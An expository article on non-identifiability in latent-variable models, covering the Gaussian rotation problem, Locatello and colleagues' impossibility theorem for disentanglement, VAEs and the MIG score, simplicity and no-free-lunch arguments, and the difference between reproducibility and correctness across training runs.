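# Whether non-identifiability matters when training selects among equally likely solutions

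## Hidden variables, likelihood and solutions that fit equally well

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains observed data by unobserved quantities, called latent variables. Machine-learning researchers fit such models to images, sounds and other measurements in the hope of recovering the factors that produced them, such as the position and colour of an object from the pixels of a photograph. But two models can have quite different latent variables and still give the observed data exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Statisticians call this old problem non-identifiability.

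Researchers disagree about how much non-identifiability matters. Some regard it as a serious limit on unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data). Others conclude only that anyone who wants particular latent variables should state the assumptions that favour them. Still others think it nearly irrelevant, because the network's design and the way it is trained already select one solution.

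### Drawing data in two steps

Most work on the question starts by assuming that data are generated in two steps, as described in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). First, a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d) is drawn at random from a distribution p(z), the prior. Then the observation x is drawn at random from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. For images, one coordinate of z might be the object's position and another the lighting. The coordinates are assumed to be independent, so the prior is a product of d separate distributions. The latent variables that generated the data are called the ground-truth factors. A fitted model has its own latent variables, and these assumptions don't guarantee that they match the ground-truth factors.

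Since z is unknown, the probability that a model assigns to an observation x has to add up all the ways of arriving at x:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

This quantity, as a function of the model's parameters, is the likelihood. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters to make the observed data as probable as possible. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted p(x) comes close to the true distribution of x. But the integral removes z, so a good fit is evidence only that p(x) is right. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) says the other distributions that such a model learns, including those over its latent variables, are generally "quite meaningless".

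### When the data settle the parameters

A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. In symbols, if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every x, then θ₁ = θ₂. Two different settings that do produce the same distribution are observationally equivalent.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with a coin. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, enough flips will determine θ. But if a computer program instead draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is above zero, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84 percent of the time, and so does a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 50. No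 number of printouts can distinguish these two pairs, and a better estimation method wouldn't help because the problem is in the model.

The strict definition is too demanding because it rules out harmless changes, such as recovering temperature in different units or listing it second instead of first. Theorists therefore prove identifiability "up to" a stated class of harmless changes. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) write this as f(g(z)) = h(z), where g generates the data from the factors, f is the learned map back, and h is some member of the allowed class. Their running example is an electrical circuit whose four factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The table applies the usual classes of change to this circuit and adds rotation as a special case of a linear map.

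| Allowed change | Example, starting from (T, R, I, V) | Does each coordinate still track one factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | (R, T, V, I) | Yes |
| Sign flip and rescaling | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) | Yes |
| Separate nonlinear stretching of each coordinate | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) | Yes |
| Rotation | ((T + R)/√2, (R − T)/√2, I, V) | Generally no |
| Any invertible linear map | four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V | Generally no |

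All five are invertible, so they keep all the information about the factors. The last column concerns disentanglement. A representation is disentangled when each coordinate tracks one ground-truth factor, so that changing one factor changes only one coordinate. No formal definition is universally accepted, but the proposed definitions share this idea. A theorem that guarantees recovery up to an invertible linear map therefore guarantees that the representation keeps the information about the factors, but not that any coordinate corresponds to one of them.

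### A rotation that leaves no trace in the data

Take two ground-truth factors z₁ and z₂, each an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Let a linear map turn them into two measurements:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂

The measurements are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The variance of x₁ is 4 + 1 = 5, the variance of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1. These three numbers determine p(x), because a zero-mean Gaussian distribution depends only on its variances and covariances.

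Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each of these has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly Gaussian variables means that they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same prior as z₁ and z₂. To get from them to the measurements, undo the rotation inside the map. Since z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, the new map is

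x₁ = (3u₁ − u₂)/√2 and x₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2

The variances are (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the covariance is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. These are the same three numbers, so p(x) is the same, and so is the likelihood on any data set.

The two models still give different latent values for the same measurement. For (3, 1), the first model gives (1, 1) and the second gives roughly (1.41, 0). Both u₁ and u₂ mix z₁ and z₂ in equal shares, so changing z₁ alone changes both. If z₁ were position and z₂ were size, neither u₁ nor u₂ would represent position alone or size alone.

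If x = Az and R is any rotation, then x = (ARᵀ)(Rz), and the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ in both cases, whatever the angle of rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this by counting equations. The covariances of the data supply about n²/2 equations for the n² entries of A. With two measurements, there are three equations for four unknowns, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined. Statisticians have known this for decades as the factor-rotation problem.

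Replacing the linear map with a neural network does not solve this problem. As Khemakhem and colleagues point out, the network can undo the rotation as its first operation. The rotation then leaves p(x) unchanged but changes p(z|x), the distribution of latent values given an observation, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret the latent variables.

### Linear and nonlinear mixtures

The example relies on a property peculiar to Gaussians. A cloud of independent standard Gaussian points is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. If z₁ and z₂ were instead independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points would fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation would stand that square on its corner. In the tilted square the coordinates depend on each other, because when one is at its extreme the other has to be 0. The assumption of independence therefore excludes the rotated solution.

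Independent component analysis, or ICA, exploits this. *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined it as a search for the linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the components. As *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) restates Comon's identifiability result, linear ICA recovers the true sources up to permutation and rescaling, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. A single Gaussian source is harmless because there is no other Gaussian source to rotate it with. The result has practical uses, such as separating signals that have become mixed in several sensors.

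This result does not extend to nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components, and that they differ in far more than order and scale. For example, one can keep x₁ as the first component and use the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁ as the second. That percentile is independent of x₁ by construction, whatever the true sources were. Scrambling x₁ and x₂ together in different ways before applying the same method gives endless other solutions. Requiring the sources to be non-Gaussian no longer rules out these alternatives.

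Images of objects depend nonlinearly on factors such as position and lighting, so this negative result is the relevant one for neural networks. A 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues extends it to disentangled representations. The negative result applies when data points are drawn independently and nothing else is observed. Time series with enough structure, or an extra observed variable such as a class label, can make nonlinear models identifiable again under further conditions.

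### The variational autoencoder

Much of this dispute centres on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* because nobody can compute the integral for p(x) directly when p(x|z) is a neural network. A VAE therefore has two networks. The decoder, p(x|z), maps latent variables to data. The encoder takes each observation and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over plausible latent values, normally a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each coordinate. Researchers usually take the means as the learned representation.

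In place of the likelihood, training maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can accurately reconstruct x from latent values drawn from the encoder's output. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Here it penalizes the encoder's output for departing from the prior, which limits how much information about x the latent variables carry.

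The name comes from a second way of writing the same quantity, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive:

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of z given x. A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. Two models with the same p(x) have the same likelihood but can have different divergences, so the ELBO may be higher for one than the other. This is how a VAE can come to favour some axes over others.

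The standard prior for a VAE is an isotropic Gaussian, the same distribution as in the rotation example, so the likelihood does not determine the orientation of the latent axes.

### Scoring disentanglement

To check whether a trained model's axes align with the underlying factors, researchers need data whose factors they know, usually synthetic images. The dSprites data set, for example, consists of simple two-dimensional shapes that vary in scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), which researchers can compute on such data.

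Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor v, compute the mutual information between v and every latent coordinate. Take the highest value, subtract the second highest, and divide by the entropy H(v), which is the total uncertainty about v. MIG is the average of this over all factors:

MIG = average over v of [I(best coordinate; v) − I(second-best coordinate; v)] / H(v)

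The score runs from 0 to 1. Horizontal position in dSprites takes 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If the most informative coordinate carries 4 of those bits and the next most informative carries 1, position contributes (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

The subtraction is what makes the score sensitive to rotation. In the 45-degree example, u₁ and u₂ each carry half a bit about z₁, so the gap is zero, and likewise for z₂. That model scores 0. Its unrotated twin scores 1, with the same likelihood to the last decimal. (For continuous variables the calculation needs bins; *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes sorting each coordinate of 10,000 encoded points into 20 of them.)

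However, a low MIG does not always mean that factors are mixed. The gap also closes when two coordinates each track position faithfully, and Chen and colleagues intended that penalty because they wanted compact representations. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that the gap also shrinks when the latent variables carry hardly any information. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that every such score depends on assumptions about the factors and the encoder, and can be too high or too low when those assumptions fail.

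### One run, one solution

Training begins with random weights in both networks. The computer picks a small random batch of data points (100 in the 2013 experiments), encodes them, adds random noise to obtain latent samples, and decodes those. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to raise the ELBO, and changes the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this with new batches until the ELBO stops improving.

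Chance therefore enters through the starting weights, the batches and the noise. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. Changing the seed leaves the data, architecture and objective unchanged, so repeating the training with different seeds is the natural way to test how much the outcome depends on chance. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models, using 50 seeds for every combination of method, setting and data set.

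Each of those runs ended with one set of latent variables, although rotations of that set have the same likelihood. The ELBO, the architecture, the optimizer, some regularity in the images or the random seed may have determined which set a run reached. The questions are which of these determines the result, whether another run would reach the same latent variables, and whether those would be the ground-truth factors.

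## What the impossibility theorem proves, and whether it only demands stated assumptions

The rotation example depended on the roundness of the Gaussian prior. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for every prior with independent coordinates. They concluded that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is "fundamentally impossible without inductive biases". An inductive bias is anything in the model, objective, optimizer or data format that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Every real training procedure has such biases, so it is not obvious what the theorem rules out.

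### Theorem 1

Let z have at least two coordinates, and let its density be any product of separate densities, p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible latent values onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and every j, except on a set of probability zero.

The condition on the derivatives means that changing any single factor changes every coordinate of f(z). Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) completely entangled.

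Theorem 1 holds for any prior of product form, but the maps f that it guarantees depend on the prior. It implies that any model with the right latent variables z has alternatives whose latent variables are entangled with z. Such an alternative uses f(z) as its latent variables, and its decoder applies the inverse of f before the original decoder's computation, so the observations x are unchanged. The theorem does not imply that every alternative to z is entangled with it (swapping two identically distributed factors is a harmless alternative), or that every method fails on every data set.

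For non-Gaussian factors, this requires a curved map f and a decoder flexible enough to undo it. The theorem therefore does not contradict Comon's result for linear mixtures, where the rival decoder is not available. The restriction to product priors matters less than it seems. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for other priors, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that no fixed prior on the latent variables is enough for identifiability when observations are drawn independently.

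The proof is a recipe for f:

1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which gives independent coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Suppose two factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so step 1 changes nothing, and take the point (0.841, 0.5). A standard Gaussian variable falls below 1 with probability 0.841 and below 0 with probability 0.5, so step 2 gives (1, 0). Rotating this point by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707). A standard Gaussian variable falls below 0.707 with probability 0.760, so mapping the point back to the square gives about (0.760, 0.760).

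If z₁ drops to 0.5 while z₂ stays at 0.5, the point (0.5, 0.5) maps to (0, 0). Rotation leaves the origin fixed, so the point maps back to (0.5, 0.5). Both new coordinates have dropped from 0.760 to 0.5, although only z₁ changed.

The rotation acts on the Gaussian cloud, and the last step maps the result back into the square. Rotating the square itself would make the coordinates dependent. With two factors, any angle except a multiple of 90 degrees works, which gives the infinite family. For more factors, Locatello and colleagues use a family of reflections with one adjustable number.

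### Two worlds with the same data

Theorem 1 is about distributions and does not mention learning. The step to learning methods needs a further argument, which is easiest to check when written with probabilities. Call a prior together with a decoder a "world". In world A the ground-truth factors are z. In world B they are f(z), and the decoder applies the inverse of f first. For simplicity, suppose that there is no noise, so that an image determines its factors. The argument has three premises:

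1. Images have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do data sets of any size.
2. A training procedure receives a data set and some random numbers of its own, and nothing else that depends on the world.
3. No informative representation is disentangled in both worlds.

The last of these needs a short proof. Suppose some coordinate r of the representation depends only on z₁ and also only on one coordinate of f(z). If z₂ changes while z₁ stays fixed, r cannot change, but that coordinate of f(z) does, because all the derivatives are non-zero. So r stays the same while the only thing it depends on varies. Since this holds almost everywhere, r is constant and carries no information.

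From the first two premises it follows that the procedure's output has the same distribution in both worlds. Let a be the probability that the output is disentangled with respect to z, and b the probability that it is disentangled with respect to f(z). No single output can be both, so

a + b ≤ 1

and in at least one of the two worlds the procedure succeeds no more than half the time. Collecting more images does not help. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest-neighbour classification converges to the right answer with unlimited data.

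The inequality limits only the sum of a and b, so procedures that perform very differently can all satisfy it. A procedure with a = 1 and b = 0 recovers the true factors on every run if the world is A. One that settles on either solution by chance might have a = b = ½, and a useless one has a = b = 0. The experiment with 12,000 models was an attempt to find out empirically which of these an actual VAE resembles.

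### More than two worlds

Suppose K worlds share the same data distribution and every pair of them is entangled. By the same reasoning, the K success probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/K.

Such collections are easy to construct with two factors. Applying the recipe with rotations of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80 degrees gives nine worlds. The map from any one of them to any other is a rotation in the Gaussian coordinates by between 10 and 80 degrees, so every pair is entangled. No procedure can succeed more than about 11 percent of the time, averaged over the nine worlds. Finer spacing gives more worlds and lowers this limit.

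Perfect disentanglement is a strict standard, and almost anyone would accept a representation whose axes are one degree off. But allowing an error of just under 5 degrees doesn't change the bound for the nine worlds, because no set of axes can be that close to two others that are 10 degrees apart. If the allowed error is just under 15 degrees, the same argument still works for three worlds, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the bound is one third.

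The plain average treats all K worlds as equally probable. If their probabilities differ, the expected success rate is at most the probability of the most likely world. Someone who is 99 percent sure of world A can therefore expect to succeed 99 percent of the time by using a procedure that always arrives at z, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But that person still has to justify the 99 percent, and can't do so from the images, because they are equally probable in every one of these worlds.

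### Why the optimizer and the architecture do not escape

Nobody trains on the likelihood alone, and the architecture and the optimizer also favour some solutions. A common reply to the theorem is that this removes the ambiguity in practice, but the two-worlds argument holds however the procedure chooses a solution. The convolutional layers, the ELBO, the optimizer, the stopping rule and the random seed are all parts of the procedure that turns a data set into a representation. They influence how the total of at most 1 divides between a and b, but they cannot raise that limit.

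Suppose an architecture recovers the true factors in 95 percent of runs when the images come from world A. Then at most 5 percent of those runs recover the factors of world B. If the images had come from world B instead, with the same distribution, the same code would fail at least 95 percent of the time, and the loss would look the same.

Avoiding the theorem's conclusion requires making one of its premises false. Labels do this because they carry information about the world that the images lack. In a later doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) found that imprecise labels for about 0.01 to 0.5 percent of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled representations on seven data sets. For 100,000 images, that would be 10 to 500 labels. Choosing settings by comparing disentanglement scores also uses labels, since the scores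 require known factors. The other way to avoid the conclusion is to assume that world B is impossible, or at least improbable.

### Biases on the model and on the data

Locatello and colleagues wrote that, despite their theorem, the task is not necessarily "an impossible endeavour in practice", because real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. They said success requires biases both on the models, "so that we find a specific set of solutions", and on the data sets, "such that these solutions match the true generative model".

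In terms of the two worlds, the bias on the model makes *a* large and *b* small, and the bias on the data set is the assumption that the world is A. An engineer can build the first bias into the code, but the second is a claim about where the data came from, which engineering can't make true. This is a no-free-lunch result in the ordinary sense of the phrase, because whatever a procedure gains in one world, it loses in another.

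The theorem does not strictly require researchers to state their assumptions. An unstated preference hidden in a convolutional decoder is exactly as likely to succeed as one that its designer has written down. Locatello and colleagues added the call to make biases explicit to the mathematics as advice. The advice is good because nobody can check a claim about the data that nobody has formulated, and a false claim does not show up as a worse fit.

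*Position* (2026) urges scientists to look for identifying structure before they build more complex models, and uses the theorem as a worked example. Its remedy is the same extra observed variable used to make nonlinear ICA identifiable, with a restriction on how that variable changes the latent distribution. The vague task of finding good latent variables then becomes a problem with definite conditions, and one can ask whether a given data set meets them.

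Other researchers restrict the decoder. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studied conformal maps, which preserve angles locally. They proved that these maps determine the factors up to order, sign, shift and a common scale when there are three or more factors with reasonably smooth densities, at most one of which is Gaussian. They also proved that volume-preserving maps do not determine the factors at all. Both restrictions rule out most nonlinear decoders, but only conformality is enough to identify the factors, so stating an assumption does not guarantee that it is strong enough. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by how they act on the observed variables, for example by which parts of the observation each one affects. Their conditions do not depend on the distribution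 of the factors, so the factors may be statistically dependent.

These results let researchers respond to the theorem by choosing a suitable condition. The theorem still matters because they have to show that photographs or recordings satisfy that condition. They can't show this from the data alone if an entangled process outside the restricted class could produce the same data.

### Wolpert's theorems

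The name "no free lunch" comes from theorems that David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The best-known one for supervised learning is that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples when every possible problem has equal weight. For problems with two classes, that average is 50 percent.

An example with three inputs shows why. Each input is labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of two inputs and predicts the third. Whatever those two labels are, exactly two of the eight labellings match them, and these two differ on the third input. Any prediction is therefore right for one and wrong for the other. Wolpert scores a learner only on inputs outside the training set, which *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares to having a search algorithm visit only points it has not yet sampled.

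Wolpert's reasoning resembles the two-worlds argument, since in both cases two possibilities agree on everything the learner sees. But his conclusion is about an average over all problems and depends on weighting them equally, while the bound a + b ≤ 1 holds for a single pair of worlds. An objection to the weights therefore applies to Wolpert's theorem but not to the bound. Dismissing the pair requires a reason to believe in one of its worlds over the other.

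The two results also differ in whether later evidence can help. Someone can look up the label of the third input. Practitioners routinely do this when they test models on held-out examples, and it works well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, calculate that if one chose the best of 100 million classifiers on 20,000 held-out examples, its error on new data would be within 3.4 percent of the measured error with more than 99 percent probability. But held-out images can't help choose between z and f(z), because both models predict them equally well.

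### The objection that the rival worlds are contrived

Any no-free-lunch theorem is open to the objection that the strange cases it depends on don't matter. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes this objection: "The only chance for learning is to exclude such artificial cases."

Goldblum and colleagues developed this reply in detail. They measured strangeness by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given string of data. Almost all strings are incompressible. Fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so an average over all possible data sets is in effect an average over noise, from which nobody can learn. Real data sets, by contrast, compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also found evidence that neural networks are biased toward compressible data. Image networks generalized well on airline-delay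 records and other tables rearranged as pictures. The language model GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose, and even untrained language models with random weights gave simple sequences higher probability. They concluded that in debates about inductive biases "the no free lunch theorems should play no part".

This is a strong reply to Wolpert's theorem, but it doesn't carry over to Theorem 1. Worlds A and B produce the same images with the same probabilities, so if the images from one are compressible, so are the images from the other. All of Goldblum and colleagues' evidence concerns observable data, namely labels and sequences, and a preference for simplicity in such data cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in their latent variables.

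One can repair the objection by applying the simplicity criterion to the models. Perhaps z is the simpler explanation, and f(z) requires an unnatural transformation involving Gaussian percentiles and a rotation.

### Whether simplicity can separate z from its rotation

The linear Gaussian example is small enough to test this on. The table lists its two models, z and the rotated u, and a third, w, whose axes are about 27 degrees from those of z. All three have the same likelihood on any data set.

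| Latent variables | x₁ | x₂ | Non-zero coefficients | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2z₁ + z₂ | z₂ | 3 | 6 | 4.00 |
| u | 2.12u₁ − 0.71u₂ | 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂ | 4 | 6 | 4.24 |
| w | 2.24w₁ | 0.45w₁ + 0.89w₂ | 3 | 6 | 3.58 |

Each of the last three columns is a reasonable measure of simplicity. z and w have the same number of non-zero coefficients, and u has more. w has the smallest sum of absolute values of all possible rotations, so a researcher using this measure would reject z even if z were the truth. The sum of squares is the same for every rotation. This also happens in a neural network with a Gaussian prior, since rotating the weights in the decoder's first layer leaves their sum of squares unchanged. The standard penalty on large weights therefore cannot distinguish z from its rotations.

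Measured by program length, which may look more objective, the complexities of world A's and world B's decoders differ by at most a few lines of code, however large the decoders are. Adding a few lines that compute the inverse of f to the start of a program for world A's decoder turns it into one for world B's, and the same trick works in the other direction.

That difference can still be decisive. Suppose the rival needs 200 extra bits, and each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, as in Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction based on program length. The odds in favour of z are then 2²⁰⁰ to 1, and seeing more images never changes them, because both models give every image the same probability.

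A constant of this size also depends on the choice of programming language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any one given object the difference between two languages "can be literally anything". Theorists usually treat the choice as harmless because switching languages changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount. But in a language that automatically passes every latent input through the inverse of f, world B has the shorter program and the odds reverse. In most prediction problems, enough data will eventually outweigh an unlucky choice of language. Here they never do, so the choice of language determines the final answer.

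Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise a related objection to explanations of deep learning that appeal to simplicity, including the work of Goldblum and colleagues. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a class of models to good prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, which depends on the language used to encode it, and they conclude that the choice of language "is part of the inductive bias". They discuss prediction, but the point applies more strongly to latent variables, where no test on new data can show that the chosen language was a bad one.

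A defender of simplicity can answer that f is not built into any language that people use. In ordinary code, a program that draws a shape from its position and size is shorter than one that first has to decode both from scrambled inputs. This is a good reason to favour z for synthetic images like those in dSprites, which such a program generated. For photographs, it amounts to assuming that the world's factors are the ones that human programmers find convenient. That may well be true, but it is the kind of bias on the data set that Locatello and colleagues asked people to state. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018), which ranks causal models that fit the data equally well, explicitly assumes that the true model is the simplest one.

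*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows the same difficulty with simplicity in a related problem, that of splitting an agent's behaviour into what it wants and how well it plans. A chess player who wants to win and plans well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing, and the two descriptions are almost equally short. The paper proves that a reasonable simplicity prior does not single out the true split, and that someone who relies on it may choose a split with very bad consequences.

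Gresele and colleagues offer a different reason to call the rivals contrived. The map f depends on the prior, so world B's decoder looks adjusted to the distribution of the factors. In nature, they argue, the sources and the process that mixes them usually arise separately. At a party, for example, nobody positions the people speaking to suit the microphones. But the same argument applies in reverse, because if we start from world B, world A's decoder contains a map adjusted to the prior. A useful criterion has to distinguish the two worlds without assuming which one is true. Gresele and colleagues showed that an existing criterion from causal inference can't do this, because any model with uniformly distributed sources satisfies it, and one can construct such a model for any data.

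Their replacement constrains only the decoder, requiring that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions. According to *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, this distinguishes the true model from the rotated rivals of Theorem 1 if the true decoder meets the requirement. The decoder in the linear example does not, because raising z₁ moves the measurements in the direction (2, 0) and raising z₂ moves them in the direction (1, 1), 45 degrees away. The criterion would instead select the perpendicular solution, which is wrong because its axes are about 32 degrees from those of z.

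## Why agreement between training runs is not the same as being correct

In the linear Gaussian example, principal component analysis (PCA) computes the solution with perpendicular decoder directions. PCA is a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and it uses a fixed calculation. Scaled to variance 1, its latent variables are about 0.85z₁ + 0.53z₂ and 0.85z₂ − 0.53z₁. Fresh data from the same source give the same pair, apart from signs and a little sampling error, but the rotation is wrong each time because both variables mix the two ground-truth factors.

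### Three properties of a training procedure

One can write a training procedure as a function:

f = T(D, s, c)

Here D is the data set, s is the random seed, and c is the settings, including the architecture, objective, optimizer and stopping rule. The output f is a representation, which turns an observation into a list of numbers. T includes everything that selects among equally good solutions.

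The procedure is reproducible if a new seed alters f only by a harmless change from a stated class. It is correct if f matches the ground-truth factors up to such a change. A representation is understandable if people can tell what its coordinates track. Retraining only compares runs with each other, so it tests reproducibility but not correctness or understandability.

If every run is correct, the runs agree, because they all match the same factors. But runs can agree without being correct. PCA's runs agree whether or not the perpendicular solution generated the data, and PCA is correct only if it did.

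### How the properties come apart

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler reproducible error, fitting a straight line to a curve. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6. Every large data set leads to this line, even though the data follow a curve.

A single run can also be correct when the procedure is not reproducible, as when it settles on z or its rotation by chance.

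Correctness and understandability can conflict. In world B of the two-worlds argument, pictures of shapes might come from factors that each mix position and size. A correct representation would have these mixed coordinates, which nobody would find natural, while one with separate coordinates for position and size would be easy to understand but wrong.

Sparse autoencoders can learn understandable features that do not recur when training is repeated. A sparse autoencoder represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the features stay the same across random seeds. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable. Unstable features can also be easy to describe,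 but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that they mostly respond to rare surface patterns and that removing any one of them has little effect.

However, the unstable features together occupy subspaces that recur across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reproduces this in a synthetic model, where the autoencoder recovers the subspace that contains the true features but not the individual features. This is the same rotation problem, but it affects only part of the network's activity.

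Reproducible content can also be hard to interpret. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared the features of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, across training seeds. For each coordinate, they estimated reliability, the share of its variation between images that would reappear with a new seed. Reliability averaged 0.003 when they matched coordinates by number. After they used half of the test images to rotate one run's features to fit the other's, reliability on the other half was 0.813. Most of the content had recurred, but in different coordinates, so any interpretation of a particular coordinate would have had to be redone after retraining.

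### Statistical and structural identifiability

Nelson and colleagues define agreement and correctness separately. Let S be the set of parameter settings that minimize the expected loss, which is the average loss on unlimited data. Let f_θ be the representation for setting θ, and let H be a class of harmless changes. The representation is *statistically* ε-nearly identifiable up to H if, for any θ and θ′ in S, some h in H satisfies

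‖f_θ − h(f_θ′)‖ ≤ ε

It is *structurally* ε-nearly identifiable if, for every θ in S, some h in H satisfies

‖h(f_θ) − u‖ ≤ ε

where u gives the ground-truth factors of each observation. The double bars denote the largest distance over all observations, leaving out a set of probability zero. The tolerance ε is there because real networks never match exactly.

If two representations are each within ε of the truth up to rotation, they are within 2ε of each other up to rotation, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability with twice the tolerance. Nelson and colleagues suggest that researchers have used one word for both because the two coincide in linear ICA, where the theorems assume the data are linear mixtures of independent sources.

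Both definitions describe the minimizers of a loss, but an actual procedure T can be more or less reproducible than they suggest. PCA, for example, gives consistent results because of T, not the Gaussian likelihood. Even when a loss has a unique best representation, runs that stop before reaching it may differ.

### Decoders that preserve distances

In 2021 Roeder and colleagues proved that if two classifiers or language models make exactly the same predictions, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the representations and the label vectors span all the available dimensions. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to intermediate layers, which affect the output through a nonlinear function.

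We can split a network into an encoder f, which computes the intermediate representation, and a decoder g, which turns it into the output. The theorem assumes that any two optimal runs have the same outputs, so g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), where the primes mark the second run. This holds for autoencoders trained on squared error, because each input has a single best output. If the decoders are smooth and never give two latent values the same output, applying g and then the inverse of g′ maps the first run's latent space to the second's.

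Suppose that neither decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The map between the latent spaces then changes distances by at most a factor of (1 + L)², provided that the latent values fill a convex region (one without holes or dents). A map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which can only be a combination of rotation, reflection and shift. The two representations therefore agree up to such a change, with an error of at most

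ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c_D depends only on its number of dimensions, D. What governs ε is how much the decoder distorts distances.

The constant c_D is large, about 18.8 with three latent dimensions, so a decoder that distorts distances by up to 1 percent has a bound of about 2.7Δ. This bound restricts nothing, because no two points in the latent space are more than Δ apart. The bound falls below Δ only if the distortion is less than about 0.14 percent. The theorem identifies a property that favours agreement, but it can't explain the agreement between ordinary networks unless they distort distances very little. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to test, but cite evidence that common techniques, such as weight decay, push networks towards less distortion.

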